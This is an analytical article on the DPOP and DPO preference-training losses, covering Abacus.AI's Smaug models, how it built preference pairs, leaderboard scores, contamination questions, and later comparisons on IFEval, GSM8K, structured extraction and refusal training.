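The base model of Smaug-34B is bagel-34b-v0.2, according to Abacus.AI's model card *Smaug 34B v0.1*. Bagel is a fine-tuned version of Yi-34B-200K, and its developer describes it as having "everything (except DPO)". Smaug-34B is therefore better for studying the effect of adding preference training, while Smaug-72B is better for studying the effect of a second round of it.

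### From test question to preference pair

Abacus.AI describes how it built the pairs in *Datasheet for Pairwise Preference ARC, HellaSwag, and MetaMath*, a document in its code repository. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. Both are multiple-choice tests, usually with four options. Abacus.AI took the correct option as the preferred response and paired it with each wrong option, so a four-option question gives three pairs.

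MetaMath has worked solutions instead of answer options. It consists largely of maths problems rewritten from the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Abacus.AI made one preference pair from each solution. In the datasheet's example, each player on a football team needs a jersey for $25, shorts for $15.20 and socks for $6.80. The preferred response adds these up to $47, and the rejected response is the same text with $52 in place of $47.

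After that number, the two responses are identical. Both multiply 16 by $47 and get $752, so the rejected response reaches the correct answer despite the wrong number. The pens example has the same structure, with one changed number followed by a long shared ending. According to the token-by-token account, DPO is most likely to lower the preferred response's probability on pairs like these. Abacus.AI does not explain in the datasheet how it chose the wrong numbers.

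The three sets differ greatly in size:

| Dataset | Training pairs | Evaluation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | 393,999 | 1,000 |
| HellaSwag | 119,715 | 30,126 |
| ARC | 3,357 | 895 |

MetaMath supplies about 76% of the training pairs. The ARC pairs come from only about 1,100 questions.

### The six tests

The leaderboard averaged scores on six tests, described in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*. Three of them, ARC, HellaSwag and GSM8K, belong to the same families as Abacus.AI's new training data. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Winogrande tests common sense. Most of the tests included solved examples at the start of the prompt, from five for GSM8K to 25 for ARC.

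The leaderboard scores are all percentages. Those for the Smaug models come from Abacus.AI's model cards, and those for MoMo come from Moreh's model card. An automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, posted the bagel scores in *Adding Evaluation Results*. It also posted a table for Smaug-34B under the same title, and those scores match Abacus.AI's.

| Test | MoMo | Smaug-72B | Gain | Bagel | Smaug-34B | Gain |
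|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 70.82 | 76.02 | +5.20 | 68.77 | 74.23 | +5.46 |
| HellaSwag | 85.96 | 89.27 | +3.31 | 83.72 | 86.76 | +3.04 |
| MMLU | 77.13 | 77.15 | +0.02 | 76.45 | 76.66 | +0.21 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.71 | 76.67 | +1.96 | 59.26 | 70.22 | +10.96 |
| Winogrande | 84.06 | 85.08 | +1.02 | 83.82 | 83.66 | −0.16 |
| GSM8K | 78.62 | 78.70 | +0.08 | 46.17 | 72.18 | +26.01 |
| Average | 78.55 | 80.48 | +1.93 | 69.70 | 77.29 | +7.59 |

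In the code repository, Abacus.AI describes Smaug-72B as nearly 2% better than the next-best open model. Its lead over MoMo is about the same size, so the next-best model may have been MoMo or a closely related model.

ARC and HellaSwag account for nearly three-quarters of Smaug-72B's total gain. GSM8K accounts for almost none, even though most of the new pairs were maths solutions. The GSM8K score rose by 0.08 points, which is less than one extra correct answer per thousand questions, and Hugging Face warns that scores vary slightly with the batch size alone. The near-identical pairs that motivated the penalty therefore had no visible effect on the test most similar to them.

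The unchanged score could mean that the maths pairs were of little use to a model that already solved 79% of the problems. It could also mean that the penalty prevented damage that plain DPO on the same pairs would have done to MoMo's arithmetic. Only a plain DPO run could distinguish between these explanations.

For Smaug-34B, by contrast, more than half of the total gain came from GSM8K. Bagel started 32 points below MoMo on that test, so it had far more to learn from the worked solutions.

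### What multiple-choice scores can detect

Only GSM8K required the model to write out an answer. On the other five tests, the leaderboard's software computed the log-probability the model gave to each option. On most of these tests, it took the option with the highest log-probability as the model's choice, after adjusting for length on ARC and HellaSwag. On TruthfulQA, it computed the share of probability the model gave to the true options.

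These scores depend only on how the options' probabilities compare with one another. Suppose the correct option and a wrong one of the same length both start with log-probabilities near −20, and training lowers the correct one to −40 and the wrong one to −60. The correct option is now about 500 million times less likely than before, but the model still gets the question right. A model's scores can therefore improve on five of the six tests despite severe likelihood displacement.

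The new ARC and HellaSwag pairs also train the models on almost exactly the same comparison as the tests, between a correct and a wrong option for the same kind of question. Plain DPO trains this comparison too, so one would expect these gains from preference training on such pairs with or without a penalty. The gains are similar in the two models (5.20 and 5.46 points on ARC, 3.31 and 3.04 on HellaSwag) despite their different training histories.

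The penalty's benefit would most plausibly appear on GSM8K, where the model has to write a complete solution and a fall in the probability of correct solutions could matter. The two Smaug models gained 0.08 and 26.01 points on this test, but the larger gain has other possible causes.

### Data, loss and base model

The leaderboard scores show only how each Smaug model differs from its base model. Neither the model cards nor the repository reports a DPO run with the same data and starting model. In both, Abacus.AI writes that DPOP outperforms DPO, including on pairs with dissimilar wording, and refers readers to Pal and colleagues' paper for the method and training details.

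Abacus.AI's writing gives reasons to credit the data. In the datasheet, its researchers report that fine-tuning on the new pairs improves reasoning more than existing datasets do, a claim about the pairs and not the loss. Karkhanis, Pal and Naidu, who also co-wrote the DPOP paper, reported in *Sharper LLMs* (January 2024) that datasets rich in reasoning consistently raised GSM8K scores. In the same experiments, they found that alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning could help balance performance across several measures.

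Smaug-34B was also trained with more than one method. In a discussion on its model page, Abacus.AI wrote that it had used "only SFT and DPO, and our training tricks" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions could by itself account for a large part of a 26-point gain, since bagel solved fewer than half of the GSM8K problems beforehand.

That discussion, *The model card is wrong base_model*, began as a dispute over Smaug-34B's base model. The user who opened it, fblgit, compared Smaug-34B's parameters with those of several related models and found a similarity of 38.44% with bagel-34b-v0.2 but 45.39% with its sibling, nontoxic-bagel-34b-v0.2. fblgit concluded that Abacus.AI had started from the sibling. Abacus.AI repeatedly denied this and asked fblgit to describe the method. Another participant pointed out that similar training can push two models derived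 from the same base in similar directions.

The accusation is unproven. A third bot post, titled *Adding Evaluation Results*, lists the sibling's average as 74.69%, with 58.45% on GSM8K and 72.70% on TruthfulQA. If the sibling was the base, Smaug-34B's average gain would shrink from 7.59 points to 2.60, and its TruthfulQA score would have fallen by 2.48 points. If the base was bagel, as Abacus.AI maintains, the sibling's scores still show that a model of the same family could gain 12 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA without Abacus.AI's data. Evidently, other methods could have produced much of Smaug-34B's improvement.

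### Contamination figures on the model cards

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. Abacus.AI checked for this with a publicly available detection program, which needs a second model for comparison. The comparison model was Llama 7B for the larger models and bagel for Smaug-34B. Higher figures from the program are stronger signs of contamination.

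| Model | Who ran the check | ARC | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaug-72B | Abacus.AI | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| MoMo | Abacus.AI | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | Abacus.AI | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MoMo | Moreh | not given | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Smaug-34B | Abacus.AI | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Abacus.AI notes that this program often gives very high figures for GSM8K, and ran it on Llama-2-70B to show this. Moreh reported a GSM8K figure of 0.47 for MoMo, while Abacus.AI reported 1.00 using the same program, which supports some scepticism about it. Moreh does not state which comparison model it used, so the difference may come from that choice.

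The ARC figure is the same for MoMo and Smaug-72B, which suggests that Abacus.AI's training did not add ARC test questions. The check cannot show whether the training added GSM8K questions, because MoMo's GSM8K figure was already 1.00, the maximum. If GSM8K questions leaked into Smaug-72B, this may have happened long before Abacus.AI was involved. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a collection of reported cases, lists GSM8K contamination for Qwen-1.8B, a much smaller model in the same family as Qwen-72B. We can only guess whether the same is true of Qwen-72B.

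The table leaves out HellaSwag. This is the most important gap, because Abacus.AI trained on HellaSwag pairs and both models' scores on it rose by more than three points.

### The complaint that Smaug was "gamed for the leaderboard"

A user opened a thread titled *Model is Overaligned, Unusable and gamed for the leaderboard* on Smaug-72B's model page, complaining that the model did not keep its lead on tests outside the leaderboard. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations, Smaug-72B scored about 7.75 out of 10, while miqu, another model of about 70 billion parameters, scored 8.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, Smaug-72B scored 79.75 and miqu scored 82.91.

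The user had first reported an EQ-Bench score of 70.96, but revised it after learning that the compressed versions of the model used in that test were faulty. Abacus.AI replied that the corrected score was close to those of the best open models and undermined the complaint. It added that Smaug was meant to test a fine-tuning technique and improve reasoning, not conversation, and pointed to the higher MT-Bench score on the first turn. The model card gives 8.18 for the first turn and 7.34 for the second. Another user reported that answers sometimes contained odd text, such as an unrequested heading, but Abacus.AI said it had not seen this.

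These comparisons are a reason for caution about ranking models by the leaderboard, but they are not evidence against DPOP, because Miqu is a separate model with different training. The relevant comparison is between Smaug-72B and MoMo on MT-Bench, and nobody in the thread gave MoMo's score.

The sample answers on the model card also include the kind of arithmetic error that the MetaMath pairs were meant to discourage. One question asks how many students like neither blue nor green when 58% like blue, 45% like green and 22% like both. Smaug-72B calculated 58 + 45 − 22 as 83 instead of 81, so it answered 17% instead of 19%. Abacus.AI deliberately included answers with low grades in the samples, so this example does not show how often the model miscalculates.

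Later in the thread, a user asked why Abacus.AI's public files seemed to contain test data. Someone apparently from the company replied that the files were processed versions of the "train and val parts" of HellaSwag and ARC, where "val" means the validation split, a portion set aside for checking a model during development. This is harmless for ARC, because the leaderboard used a separate test split, but it may be a problem for HellaSwag, because the settings on Moreh's card show that the leaderboard scored models on the validation split itself.

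The HellaSwag questions on the leaderboard were therefore also in Abacus.AI's files. The company may not have trained on them, since the datasheet lists 30,126 HellaSwag pairs for evaluation separately from the 119,715 for training, and describes how pairs were built from the training split. But even using the validation pairs only to choose between training runs would have favoured runs that did well on the leaderboard's questions. The reply in the thread cited the contamination analysis on the model card as proof that the test data were clean, but that analysis doesn't cover HellaSwag.

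However, training on other questions of the same type seems to be enough to produce the HellaSwag gain, even without leaked questions. ARC rose by more in both models, and its test questions were not in the training pairs. Such training is permissible and common on leaderboards, but it means the average score partly measures practice on the test format.

### Contamination across the leaderboard

Independent researchers found clearer signs of inflated scores in other models on the same leaderboard. *ConStat* (2024) introduced a method that estimates how far a model's benchmark score exceeds what its performance on comparable questions would predict. For each of the three top-ranked models with 7 billion parameters, none of which was a Smaug model, the estimated excess was above 10% on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC. About 9% on GSM8K was tied to the exact test questions. The paper suggests that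 selection may be responsible, because the leaderboard had thousands of entries and developers often tuned merged models by their benchmark scores.

Inflated scores do not always change the order of models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) scored 47 public models on 3,691 questions in their original and paraphrased wording. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places, although models that the researchers had contaminated on purpose moved sharply. But the test detects memorised wording, so a model trained on thousands of other HellaSwag questions would probably keep its advantage when the questions were paraphrased.

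How much leaked answers inflate a score depends heavily on the model and the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the base version of ERNIE-5.5-Flash scores 91.21% on GSM8K but only 17.21% under stricter scoring meant to counter leaked answers, while its HellaSwag score does not change. For the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the GSM8K score drops by only about half a point. General findings about leaderboards are therefore a poor guide to Smaug-72B's scores, and the model itself would need to be checked.

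### New tests in June 2024

Hugging Face replaced the six tests in June 2024 and gave three reasons in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The tests had become too easy, with models reaching human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which had ended up in fine-tuning data. Some tests also contained errors, such as GSM8K, where the software cut off answers at a colon and unfairly penalised models that wrote longer solutions.

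The second version of the leaderboard used harder tests, including MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Abacus.AI could not have prepared Smaug-72B for this version, but the model still came sixth in the first ranking, which covered a selection of prominent models. It placed just ahead of Qwen1.5-110B, a larger model from the family Smaug-72B was built from. Hugging Face named Smaug-72B as one of five models from the old top ten whose positions had stayed relatively stable.

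Smaug-72B's sixth place on the new tests is evidence against the claim that it was good only at the old ones, but much weaker evidence that DPOP made it good. Hugging Face found that two of the new tests, GPQA and a harder version of MMLU, correlated reasonably well with the original MMLU, on which Smaug-72B had scored 0.02 points more than MoMo. The published top ten did not include MoMo, so Smaug-72B's ranking may be due mostly to Qwen-72B and Moreh's training.

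The second version has closed too. In a Hugging Face post in March 2025, burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was retired, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) confirms that updates ceased that year. *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, now lists it as an archived project that had evaluated over 11,000 models. The old results, the testing software, MoMo's weights and Abacus.AI's preference pairs are still available, so someone could still train MoMo on those pairs with plain DPO and compare the result with Smaug-72B.

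## Tests on ordinary preference data and on near-identical pairs

In *Smaug arrives!*, Abacus.AI writes that DPOP clearly beats DPO even on datasets whose paired responses differ widely in wording. The company calls this surprising, and the argument about near-identical pairs would not predict it. Other researchers have since compared the two losses on both kinds of data. DPOP scored between 0.8 and 1.6 points higher on average with models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, but neither loss was consistently better with larger models. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise, and DPOP's advantage is no more reliable on near-identical pairs than on ordinary ones.

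The claim is surprising because DPOP and DPO are the same loss unless a preferred response's probability falls below the reference model's. The penalty can therefore help on ordinary data only if preferred responses lose probability there too. They often do, as in the four-epoch run on UltraFeedback. A higher score for DPOP would not prove that these falls do harm, because the penalty also acts as extra supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which may help by itself.

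### Ordinary preference pairs

Cho and colleagues ran the most direct test on ordinary data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on the preferred responses, then trained the resulting model further with each preference loss. After three epochs on UltraFeedback (about 64,000 pairs), they tested instruction following on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Its total score averages the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts with every instruction followed, each measured under a strict and a lenient check. They repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. For mathematics, they trained the 0.5B model for one epoch on about 220,000 UltraInteract pairs and tested it on GSM8K.

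| Training loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO plus log-likelihood | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The smaller model scored 23.03 on IFEval before preference training. DPO raised the score by 2.22 points and DPOP by 3.43, so the penalty increased the gain by about half. Of the eight preference losses tested at this size, DPOP ranked third and DPO last.

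These gaps amount to a small number of test items. On IFEval, the small DPOP model followed every instruction in 116 of the 541 prompts under the lenient check and 109 under the strict check, compared with 110 and 101 for the DPO model. On GSM8K, DPOP solved 383 of 1,319 problems and DPO solved 362. If the two models had answered separate random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points for the IFEval prompts and 1.8 for GSM8K, which is larger than the observed gaps. Both models answered the same questions, so the true error is probably smaller. But Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

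With the 7B model, the two losses are practically tied. Both models followed every instruction in 379 prompts under the lenient check, and DPOP led by 364 to 362 under the strict one. DPOP's total is lower because it was less accurate on individual instructions. Cho and colleagues also trained the larger model with its weights compressed to 4 bits to save memory, so either the model's size or the compression could have removed the gain seen with the small model.

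In these tests, λ stayed at 5 while the learning rate and number of epochs were tuned for each method. An IFEval score may therefore be the best of six, from two learning rates and three epoch counts. Picking the best result raises every method's score, especially for methods whose scores vary more.

Cho and colleagues were also promoting their own method, BDPO. They tried several values of its mixture weight on the same two benchmarks and recommend the one that did best, but they tested DPOP with only one value of λ. BDPO's lead over DPOP is therefore hard to interpret. The comparison between DPOP and DPO is less open to this objection, since both were baselines and the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either.

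The results for the added log-likelihood term suggest that making the preferred response more probable does not always make a better model. The term pushes that response's probability up throughout training, and in the 100-epoch run it pushed harder than DPOP did. Yet the GSM8K score with the term was slightly lower than with plain DPO, and also lower than with DPOP. On IFEval, the 7B model scored about one point higher with the log-likelihood term than with DPOP.

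### Pairs that differ by one record

If shared wording makes DPO harmful, DPOP should have its clearest advantage on the structured data that Fodeh and colleagues use. Most of their rejected responses are correct sets of records with one label, record or link changed. They compare their own method, TAB-PO, with six baselines, including DPOP.

The experiments used six models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was first trained to produce the correct records through supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version served as the reference model. About 40% of the preference pairs came from ambiguities that experts had noticed while annotating the data. The rest imitated errors that the fine-tuned model made on held-out examples, with more pairs for the confusions it made most often.

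The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. On PV-Miner, the dataset of patient-clinician messages, "Code" and "Sub-code" are broad and narrow labels for what a passage does, and "Span" is the passage itself. On SciERC, the scientific dataset, "Relation" covers typed links between concepts, and "Coreference" covers mentions of the same concept. The table gives DPOP's score minus DPO's, using averages over three runs:

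| Model | PV-Miner Code | PV-Miner Sub-code | PV-Miner Span | SciERC Relation | SciERC Span | SciERC Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.48 | +1.30 | −0.44 | +1.79 | +1.98 | +1.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.09 | +0.40 | −0.23 | +0.25 | +0.06 | −2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.15 | +0.37 | +0.15 | +2.39 | +0.55 | +4.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.08 | −0.22 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.42 |
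| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +1.99 | +0.05 | +3.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.23 | +0.78 | −0.20 | −1.68 | −0.28 | −2.24 |

The table omits SciERC's entity labels, on which the two losses stayed within 0.6 points of each other for every model from 3B up.

DPOP scored higher in 25 of these 36 comparisons, and by 0.41 points on average across all 36. But the three scores for each model and dataset come from the same trained models, so the table contains closer to 12 independent comparisons than 36. DPOP's average was higher in nine of those 12. If the two methods were equally good, DPOP would lead in at least nine of 12 about 7% of the time by chance, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence of a real advantage. The published averages also omit the spread between runs, so differences of a few hundredths of a point can't be interpreted.

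On SciERC, the results differed by model family. DPOP's average advantage was between 1.6 and 2.3 points for the three Qwen models, while the Llama models ranged from a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 1.4. Both families were trained on the same kind of near-identical pairs, so similarity cannot explain the difference. DPO may have harmed the Qwen models more. It lowered the Relation scores of the 7B and 14B Qwen models below their supervised starting points, while DPOP raised them above those points. However, the smallest Qwen model improved under DPO and further under DPOP.

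DPOP sometimes beat DPO but still left the model with a lower score than it had before preference training. On PV-Miner Code, DPO lowered the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 5.10 points from its supervised starting point, and DPOP lowered it by 3.62. In nine of the 18 PV-Miner comparisons, the DPOP model scored lower than the supervised model it started from.

This could happen in at least two ways. The penalty may have kept the probability of the full set of records from falling while individual labels became less likely, which is the erosion that Fodeh and colleagues worry about. Or the preferred responses may rarely have fallen below the reference level, leaving DPOP nearly identical to DPO. Their training plots show the margin and where the gradient goes, but not the preferred response's log-probability, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

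Output length may also have affected the penalty. Non-empty SciERC outputs range from 116 to 3,112 tokens, so with the same loss per token, the longest would incur about 27 times the penalty of the shortest. Fodeh and colleagues do not state which λ they used, so the actual size of the penalties is unknown.

They may also have tuned the baselines poorly. IPO, the variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, did about as well as the others on SciERC but collapsed on PV-Miner. With Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 3.21 on Sub-code, 77 points below the supervised model. A failure this large suggests that the training settings did not suit IPO, and they may not have suited DPO or DPOP either.

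### Protecting tokens instead of responses

TAB-PO addresses the same problem as DPOP, but it protects individual tokens. It adds a term, which Fodeh and colleagues call a barrier, to the DPO loss. The barrier applies only to tokens of the preferred response whose probability p under the policy is below a fixed threshold, 0.87 in their reference configuration. It is the average of −log p over those tokens, multiplied by a weight of 0.5.

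The barrier does not use the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the token for a correct label a probability of 0.60, and training raises it to 0.70. The token then adds 0.15 to the preferred response's log-ratio, which makes DPOP's penalty less likely to apply. The barrier still pushes the token's probability up, because 0.70 is below the threshold of 0.87. If another token falls from 0.99 to 0.90, it subtracts about 0.10 from the log-ratio and could help to trigger DPOP's penalty, but the barrier has no effect on it because 0.90 is above the threshold. In effect, the barrier applies supervised fine-tuning to the preferred response's least likely tokens, whether or not DPO has lowered their probability.

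The barrier can also raise the probability of the tokens before two responses first differ, where the DPO gradients cancel. DPOP can do this too, but only while its penalty is active. With λ = 5, the preferred response's gradient then has a weight of six and the rejected response's has a weight of one in the opposite direction, which leaves a net weight of five towards making the shared opening more likely. This upward push stops when the preferred response regains its reference probability, even if some of the opening tokens are still unlikely.

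TAB-PO beat DPOP with all six models on Code (by an average of 4.8 points), Sub-code (5.4), Relation (6.5) and Coreference (8.0). These leads were many times the typical gap between DPOP and DPO.

One of Fodeh and colleagues' checks makes it hard to attribute all of this to the barrier. They lowered the threshold to 0.25 for Llama-3.2-3B, which should leave the barrier with few tokens to act on and make training resemble plain DPO. The Code score fell to 61.58, compared with 74.80 for the DPO baseline, and the Sub-code score fell to 48.58, compared with 70.68. Perhaps pushing only the least likely tokens is harmful because the barrier's whole weight is then concentrated on a few of them. If not, the TAB-PO and DPO runs must have differed in something besides the barrier. A TAB-PO run with the barrier switched off would have helped settle this, but their ablation table does not include one.

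The choice of data affected scores more than the choice between DPO and DPOP. When Fodeh and colleagues trained the same 3B model with TAB-PO on three rejected responses per input instead of one, its Code score rose by 3.15 points and its Sub-code score by 4.52. Replacing DPO with DPOP raised those scores by 0.09 and 0.40.

### Training a model to refuse

In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. This is the most harmful case of likelihood displacement described so far, and it arose without deliberately constructed near-copies. The prompts were unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. A second model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and when both answers to a prompt were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

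Razin and colleagues held out 15% of the data for testing, and refusal rates on those prompts fell by similar amounts. One of the three remedies they then tried was adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which prevented the drop. Another kept the DPO loss but trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which measure how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. This raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. Training on up to 15% of the pairs gave comparable results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

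The third remedy replaced the model's own answers with human-labelled answers from a varied set of models. DPO on these pairs did not reduce refusals. It raised the log-probability of the preferred responses, so DPOP's penalty would have had little effect.

Razin and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues among those who add a supervised term to the DPO loss, but they did not test DPOP's hinge penalty in this experiment. Like the supervised term, the penalty pushes up the preferred response's probability when it is active. The preferred responses lost log-probability under DPO, so the penalty would have applied to many pairs and would probably have reduced the drop in refusals. But it would have stopped acting once a response was back at its reference probability, whereas the supervised term keeps pushing the probability up.

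Neither method changes which responses the data label as preferred. In the many pairs where both responses are refusals, DPOP would keep the preferred refusal's probability from falling far below the reference model's while still lowering the other's, and that decrease could carry over to refusals in general. When both responses comply with an unsafe request, the preferred one is harmful too, so the penalty would help maintain a harmful answer's probability and the supervised term would raise it.

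Razin and colleagues found that training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate. Their filter tends to remove both kinds because they usually have higher scores than mixed pairs. This may be why filtering did better than the supervised term. It would also be a reason to expect filtering to do better than DPOP, but the experiment did not test that.

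### A case with three responses

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests DPOP on an artificial problem with three possible responses. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The training data contain 50 comparisons between the first and third responses, but only five for each of the other two pairs.

The published probabilities fit a policy with a single adjustable number, θ, in which the three responses have probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. Such a policy cannot favour the first response over the third without making the second less likely. If training starts from θ = 0, as seems likely, the results are:

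| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, θ = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.000 |
| DPO, θ = 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| DPOP, θ = 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.969 |

Under DPO, the many comparisons that favour the first response over the third raise θ, which also lowers the probability of the second response. DPOP penalises this fall in the comparisons where the second response is preferred. The penalty reverses most of the increase in θ and avoids about 70% of the loss in average reward.

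But the best response still ended up the least likely of the three, and the average reward stayed below its starting value. The lopsided data caused the failure. When each pair of responses appeared ten times, plain DPO made the second response the most likely and raised the average reward to 1.17.

This example shows that a preferred response can lose probability because of other pairs in the dataset, and that DPOP can then partly correct the loss. Experiments with real text can only suggest this effect. The responses here have no wording, so their similarity plays no role.

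### Pair similarity and model size

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also uses DPOP as a baseline for its own method, MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs and introduces them through a training curriculum. The paper reports that MixDPO beat DPOP on AlpacaEval 2.0, but that result does not show whether DPOP improved on DPO.

The table below compares DPOP with DPO. For the structured data, each difference is an average over the three scores in the earlier table.

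| Test | Pair similarity | Model | DPOP minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, IFEval | ordinary pairs | Qwen 0.5B | +1.21 |
| Cho and colleagues, IFEval | ordinary pairs | Qwen 7B | −0.27 |
| Cho and colleagues, GSM8K | reasoning pairs, similarity not given | Qwen 0.5B | +1.59 |
| Fodeh and colleagues, PV-Miner | mostly near-identical | Qwen 1.5B | +0.78 |
| Fodeh and colleagues, PV-Miner | mostly near-identical | five models, 3B to 70B | −0.03 to +0.27 |
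| Fodeh and colleagues, SciERC | mostly near-identical | Qwen 1.5B | +1.61 |
| Fodeh and colleagues, SciERC | mostly near-identical | Qwen 7B and 14B | +1.71 to +2.32 |
| Fodeh and colleagues, SciERC | mostly near-identical | Llama 3B, 8B and 70B | −1.40 to +0.10 |

DPOP was ahead in all four comparisons with models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, two of them on near-identical pairs. With larger models, it was ahead in seven of 11 comparisons and behind in four. These counts cover only the direction of each difference. The sizes are not strictly comparable across tests, because a point of F1 on record extraction is not equivalent to a point of accuracy on IFEval.

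Model size therefore separates the results somewhat better than pair similarity does. A small model has fewer parameters for treating two responses differently, so training it to make the rejected response less likely may also lower the preferred response's probability more, leaving more for the penalty to correct. This explanation is speculative, and all the models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer are Qwen models, so the pattern could equally reflect how Alibaba trained them.
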